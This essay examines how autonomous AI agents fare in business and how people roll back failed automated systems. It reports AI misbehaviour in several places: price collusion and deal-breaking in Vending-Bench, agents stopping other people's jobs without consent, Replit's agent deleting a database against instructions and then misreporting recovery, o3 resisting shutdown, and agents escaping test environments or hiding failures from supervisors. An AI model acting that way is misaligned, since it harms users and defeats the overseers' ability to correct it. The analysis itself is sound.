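Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, and the score is the agent's year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another under false names. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the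 ordinary version, though rivals would presumably reduce that.

The models also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Human shopkeepers who agreed on a minimum price would break American antitrust law, even if one of them later sold below it.

Real premises have been harder for AI agents to run. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and gave Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup, and taken in $5,700. Six months later the café was still not making a profit. Most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days running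 the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

Luna, the AI manager of the company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, had $100,000 and used it to sign a lease and hire staff, according to the podcast episode *World's first AI store manager* (2026). In September, the local news site SFGate found no customers and nothing useful for sale, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna also decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

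Entering the market was the easy part for these agents, since a bakery only had to decide whether to sell the café bread. But Andon Labs supplied the money and helped run the businesses, so the experiments can't show how suppliers would treat an agent with no company behind it.

Making money was much harder, which also limits an agent's power, because an agent that keeps losing money eventually can't pay anyone. This limit may not last long, since Claudius went from losing money to mostly avoiding losses within a year. Anthropic warned that more capable systems might have reason to acquire resources without human oversight, which is consistent with instrumental convergence. An agent also doesn't need to make a profit if it steals or has a rich backer.

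### When everyone has an agent

Even if gatekeepers approve only well-behaved agents, the agents may interfere with one another. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this with five models and 77 invented scenarios in which several people wanted something from a shared resource that couldn't satisfy them all. The researchers compared a single agent working for everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could message one another.

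In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process), but the budget was 100 million. In another setting, programmers needed to add fixes to a shared program before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full, so each new booking meant moving another patient's.

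| Setting | One agent for everyone (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | One agent each (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget**, share of the best possible result | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| **Program repairs**, share of the best possible result | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| **Clinic**, patients successfully booked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

The fourth setting was a group order or booking in which one person had made a request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

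No agent in these tests had harmful instructions. In the larger groups sharing a computing budget, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Other agents were too active. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, the agent often placed the order before it had received the message containing the request.

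Simple rules fixed much of this. When the ordering system would not complete an order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of trials that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran those trials without the rule. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's success rate from about 71% to 95%, above the single agent's rate. These results favour gatekeeping by whoever runs the shared system, because a user who carefully chose a good agent would still have been let down.

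The tests had no prices, so they are less informative about markets than they first appear. If the researchers had paid for computing out of their own funds, those with important jobs could have outbid the others, and nobody would have needed to set priorities for the group. Prices would have worked poorly in the clinic, though, because they would have favoured rich patients over urgent ones. Paliskara and colleagues also built the scenarios to create conflict, so the gaps don't measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary life.

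### Amazon against the shopping agents

The customer, the company that built an AI agent, the shop and the courts all have some claim to decide whether the agent may enter the shop. American courts have been working through this question in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want such agents in its shop, and in August 2025 it put up a technical barrier. Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to get around the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity had chosen not to have Comet identify the assistant as an AI agent,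 which made it harder for Amazon to block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

An appeals court cancelled that order in August. The act punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, and Judge Smith reasons in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On the evidence so far, it was the customer who entered Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Smith also worried that a ruling for Amazon could make ordinary customers criminals. The opinion is deliberately narrow and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions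 in other ways. Smith adds in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service.

The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. That month it filed a revised complaint against Perplexity. It also blocked Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent can't see passwords. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

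The dispute gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Perplexity and Meta had willing users and plenty of money but still couldn't count on getting their agents into the shop. The agents' wishes, if they have any, played no part.

But if Amazon's complaint is accurate, its first barrier lasted a day, and a shop can turn away only the agents it recognises. Amazon is also acting in its own interest rather than the public's. It has its own AI shopping products, and Perplexity accuses it of protecting its advertising income. A shop that refuses agents for commercial reasons could let them in a year later if that became more profitable.

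### Property depends on enforcement

Competition gives most sellers a reason to accept agents as customers. A wholesaler that turned them away would lose their orders to one that didn't, and a small shop can't turn away customers as easily as Amazon can. People who compete with agent users will want agents too. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents at once to directing a workforce, which is a large advantage over working alone.

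Money and property are mostly promises that other people keep because a court would enforce them. A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and a lease is a landlord's promise. A judge can freeze the account or end the lease, however clever the tenant is. An AI agent with no legal owner would be in a weak position even before a judge got involved, because it couldn't sue a supplier who took its money and delivered nothing.

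Criminals can trade without courts, however. Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs, opened in 2011. It held each buyer's payment until the goods arrived and published reviews of the sellers. The FBI shut it down in October 2013 by arresting its founder and seizing its servers, but a replacement opened the next month. An AI agent could trade in the same way, though probably not for things that are hard to hide, such as a large data centre.

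Courts are also slow. Amazon's case was still going on ten months after it began, whereas automated traders in the 2010 flash crash did their damage in minutes. A bank's automatic spending limits therefore protect against a fast agent better than a lawsuit does.

A legal, profitable agent is harder to stop than a criminal one. It pays its bills, so its suppliers have no reason to cut it off, and its owner wants it to continue. Courts would protect its money as the owner's property. Gradual disempowerment could come about this way without any theft or break-in. A legislature could still limit what such agents may own or control, but it would have to act against the wishes of nearly everyone doing business with them.

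## What happened after automated systems failed

Limiting a profitable AI agent may be hard, but people have reduced the autonomy of profitable machines before, usually after an accident. An autonomy rollback is a reduction or withdrawal of a system's freedom to act after it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's view relies heavily on rollbacks, because if organisations reliably make them, people can correct the mistake of giving a system too much autonomy, as they corrected bad boilers with codes and inspections.

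### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. In a review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, explains what happened if that sensor kept giving a false reading:

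1. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by a fixed amount, and the nose dropped.
2. The pilots pressed a switch to move the stabiliser back.
3. When they released the switch, MCAS reset itself, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again.
4. Each command started from wherever the stabiliser already was, so several commands could move it too far for the pilots to counter with the elevators.

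Each command was small, but nothing limited their total.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give their pilots a revised emergency procedure. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, found that the order did not mention MCAS and that the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four.

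By 3 December, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA had finished a risk analysis. It estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes, killing more than 2,900 people. The estimate covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board.

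China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. It cleared the aircraft to fly again on 18 November 2020. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) describes the grounding as the longest of a jetliner in American history.

Regulators removed MCAS from service and allowed it back only after engineers had limited it. It now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and stops before the pilots lose the ability to counter it. This is a good example of the rollback that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but regulators acted only after a second crash.

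### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows an index of American shares. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs began trading the contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

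The futures exchange, CME Group, already had an automatic rule that paused trading when a price was about to fall too far too fast. The rule stopped trading for five seconds. By the exchange's own account, the futures stopped falling at that point, though shares reached their lowest prices slightly later.

Regulators took weeks to act. On 18 May they proposed a pause in trading whenever a large company's share price moved by 10% within five minutes, and they expected exchanges to start using the rule on 11 June, HousingWire reported. In April 2013 a better system began replacing that rule. It keeps trades within a band around each share's recent price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

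The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the price bands permanent after six extensions of the trial. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, cited evidence that the bands had reduced sudden, temporary price swings. In more than 90% of cases, a share price at the edge of its band moved away in under five seconds, without a trading pause. The bands also caused problems on 24 August 2015, when they set off more than a thousand pauses, and exchanges later had to change how trading resumed after a pause.

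Nobody took autonomy away from trading programs as a group. They continued to buy and sell without human approval, but within tighter limits.

### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the accident as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

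California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging. Cruise said it had played officials the whole video, but a review it commissioned found that a poor internet connection had disrupted the playback and that its employees had never pointed out the dragging. The department got a full copy on 13 October, so about half the delay was because officials didn't know what had happened.

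Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars. It returned to a few cities in 2024 with human drivers at the wheel, but that December General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

Waymo, its main rival, kept expanding. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 by February 2026. It also issued several recalls, which for robotaxis are usually software updates. The recalls grew from 444 cars in February 2024 to 672 that June, 1,212 in May 2025 and 3,067 in December 2025, mainly because the fleet was growing.

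The December recall came after Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by late November, five of them after Waymo first updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Waymo's growth may well be good for safety, since its published data show far fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers cause, but the district had found a fault and had no power to stop the cars.

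### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The method, later known as Robodebt, divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the calculation would show A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those without work, so the person would appear to owe money.

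Officials had previously used such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Ministers expected cases to rise from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would need a change in the law. Complaints became national news around the end of 2016. The government defended the scheme until November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case and stopped raising debts from averages alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. A royal commission later heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

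Income averaging has not been used again as the sole basis for a debt. The program had no goals and could not defend itself. It lasted because ministers and senior officials wanted the savings, and because most of its victims had little money or influence.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, posted antisemitic abuse and praised Hitler in July 2025. xAI blamed a change to the instructions given to the model and said the change had been active for 16 hours. The company deleted posts, stopped Grok's text replies and removed the instructions. It released a new version of the model the next day, and text replies soon returned.

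xAI restored its chatbot quickly and didn't have to satisfy an outside inspector first, which gives some support to the AI Futures Project's view that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. The US Defense Department also announced a contract with xAI within a week. But a chatbot that posts insults is much easier to repair than an aircraft, and restoring it after removing the bad instructions wasn't obviously reckless.

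Outsiders did intervene six months later, when Grok was producing sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and xAI restricted its image editing. Both countries restored access within weeks.

### Agents at work

Companies have also restricted AI agents after smaller accidents. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it not to change anything, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Within days, Replit's chief executive apologised and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. The company also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code, though customers could still let the agent work alone.

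The same month, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The union said calls were increasing and managers were having to answer them. In August the bank admitted it had misjudged how many staff it needed and let the 45 workers keep their jobs. People took back some of the work, but the bank also kept the AI system.

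### Comparing the delays

| Case | Harm | Who intervened | Delay | What happened to the autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **737 MAX** | 346 deaths | Aviation regulators | 135 days from the first crash to the American grounding | Returned after 20 months with tighter limits |
| **Flash crash** | $1 trillion in market value, mostly recovered | The exchange's automatic rule, then regulators | Minutes for the pause, 36 days for new rules | Continued within new limits |
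| **Cruise** | One serious injury | California regulator | 22 days | Returned only with human drivers, then ended |
| **Waymo and school buses** | Repeated violations, no reported injuries | Waymo, during a federal investigation | Under three months from a widely seen violation to the recall | Continued with new software |
| **Robodebt** | Over A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts, severe distress | The government, facing a court case | Nearly three years from the first national news reports | Income averaging ended |
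| **Grok, July 2025** | Public abuse | xAI | Less than a day | Returned within days |
| **Replit** | One customer's live database | Replit | Days | Continued with new barriers |
| **Commonwealth Bank** | Strain on staff and callers | The bank, after union pressure | About a month | Continued alongside the staff |

How quickly operators responded depended more on whether the failure embarrassed them at once, and on how much they gained by carrying on, than on how much harm the failure did. xAI took less than a day to deal with insults, while the Australian government took almost three years to stop unlawful debts. The fastest useful response, the exchange's pause, came from a rule written before the crash.

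A simple relation shows why delay matters:

harm before correction = harm per day × days until detection and decision

Robodebt raised A$1.76 billion in debts over roughly 1,600 days, an average of A$1.1 million a day. About 1,050 of those days came after the first national news reports. If the rate was constant, nearly A$1.2 billion of the debt, about two-thirds, arose after the problem was public. Better detection would have helped very little in those years, because the government already had the information and chose not to act on it.

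The relation is less useful for rare disasters. The FAA's estimate of 2,900 deaths in 45 years is about 0.18 deaths a day for the full fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Airlines were flying fewer than 400 in early 2019, so at that rate they would average about two deaths over the 132 days between the crashes. The actual number was 157. One crash can't disprove an average, because deaths in air crashes come all at once, but two crashes so close together suggest that the FAA's estimate was much too low.

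Harm per day can also grow while people are deciding what to do, so a slow decision does much more damage when adoption is fast. Suppose a faulty AI agent costs a company £1,000 a day, and the company takes 30 days to notice and 10 more to stop it. The loss is £40,000. If the company keeps adding copies and the daily loss grows by 10% a day, the total is about £443,000. Stopping the agent as soon as somebody noticed would have saved 25% of the loss in the steady case and 63% in the growing case.

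### The failures nobody hears about

These cases are famous partly because the failures were visible, happened at a known time and place, and were easy to blame on a particular system. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and a flight recorder. Robodebt's errors were harder to see, but each victim received a letter demanding money. In contrast, a job applicant wrongly rejected by software usually gets no evidence of the mistake.

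In the Capitalisn't podcast episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan describes software sold around 2018 that claimed to judge job applicants from their body language and facial expressions in a 30-second video. He called it an "elaborate random-number generator". Employers still found it useful because it gave them a seemingly objective way to reduce a thousand applications to twenty. They had little reason to check whether it worked, and the applicants it rejected couldn't tell whether it did.

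Suppose, using invented numbers, that automated systems fail in 1,000 places. The failure is obvious in 100 of them, and people roll back 90 of those systems. The failure is hard to see in the other 900, and people roll back only 45. Someone who reads only about the obvious failures will conclude that people roll back 90% of failed systems, but the true figure is 13.5%.

The bias could also run the other way. Companies often abandon a disappointing agent after a small trial without announcing it, so many successful rollbacks also go unreported. The famous cases are good evidence that rollbacks can happen, but since nobody has a good count of either group, they are poor evidence of how often.

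### What a rollback needs

Somebody has to notice the failure, have the authority to stop the system, and have another way to get the work done. The system also has to let people stop it.

Independent records help people notice failures. Aircraft carry recorders that the flight software can't rewrite, and the Lion Air recorder helped investigators link the two crashes. California's regulator relied on Cruise to supply video, which delayed the regulator by about ten days. Replit's agent gave a user false information about whether he could recover his data, probably by mistake. A more capable agent might write the reports its supervisors read, and could use them to hide a failure if it had a reason to. Companies can reduce this danger by keeping records where the agent can't change them.

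The authority to stop a failing system varied from case to case. A regulator could ground every 737 MAX in its airspace, but the school district in Austin couldn't keep Waymo's cars away from its buses. The Australian government had the authority to stop Robodebt all along but didn't want to use it. Authority is weakest over open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Airlines fell back on older aircraft to replace the 737 MAX and cancelled flights they couldn't cover, which was expensive but bearable. The Commonwealth Bank could easily reverse its decision because the 45 employees hadn't yet lost their skills or found other work. A bank that had run its call centres with AI for ten years would have to recruit and train new staff while customers waited. A successful system can become harder to withdraw, even if it doesn't resist, because people stop practising the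 work it does.

None of these systems tried to avoid a rollback. MCAS counteracted the pilots' commands, but it had no model of the regulator and couldn't keep a grounded aircraft in service. The resistance came from people, as when Boeing defended the aircraft and Australian ministers defended Robodebt. An agent that can represent its own shutdown, as o3 apparently could in tests, might resist it directly. Agents have already left their test environments, which shows that an intended barrier may not hold. An agent could also try to persuade its owners to keep it running.

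If each of these four conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In practice they could fail together. An agent that deceives its supervisors keeps them from noticing the problem and gives the people with authority a reason not to intervene. Past rollbacks tested fairly well whether people noticed a failure, had the authority to act and had a fallback, but they provide almost no evidence about systems that resist being rolled back.

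### Autonomy is still growing

Successful rollbacks haven't stopped the overall growth of autonomy. Cruise is gone, but far more driverless taxis are on American roads now than when it lost its permits. Figures for Claude Code suggest that coding agents have also become more independent since the Replit accident. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that normal technologies develop this way, since flying also expanded for decades while each crash made it safer. Their argument requires people to correct dangerous uses of autonomy, which they can do even while its total use grows.

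In the podcast, Narayanan gives medicine as a reason for cautious optimism. Medical devices need approval from American regulators whether or not they use AI, and patients can sue doctors who rely on it too heavily. Surveys show that many doctors use AI, but Narayanan says most use it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Luigi Zingales, one of the hosts, calls this partly wishful thinking, because some people in Silicon Valley want to abolish the rules. Narayanan answers that if they succeeded, the problem would be more with democracy than with AI. He may be right about where the blame would lie, but withdrawing a failed system would still be much harder without a regulator to order it.

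He also agreed that competition with China could weaken the usual restraints on new technology. Military plans are the clearest example. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November 2026 set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. According to the memo, the command's mission is to rapidly build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and use them in combat. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws in time, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

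People can fly drones by remote control, so more drones don't necessarily mean more machine decisions. But jamming can cut the connection to the pilot, which gives armies a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. The conditions for a rollback are also harder to meet in war. Secrecy and destroyed equipment make failures harder to investigate, and a commander who withdraws a faulty weapon faces an enemy who may still be using a similar one.
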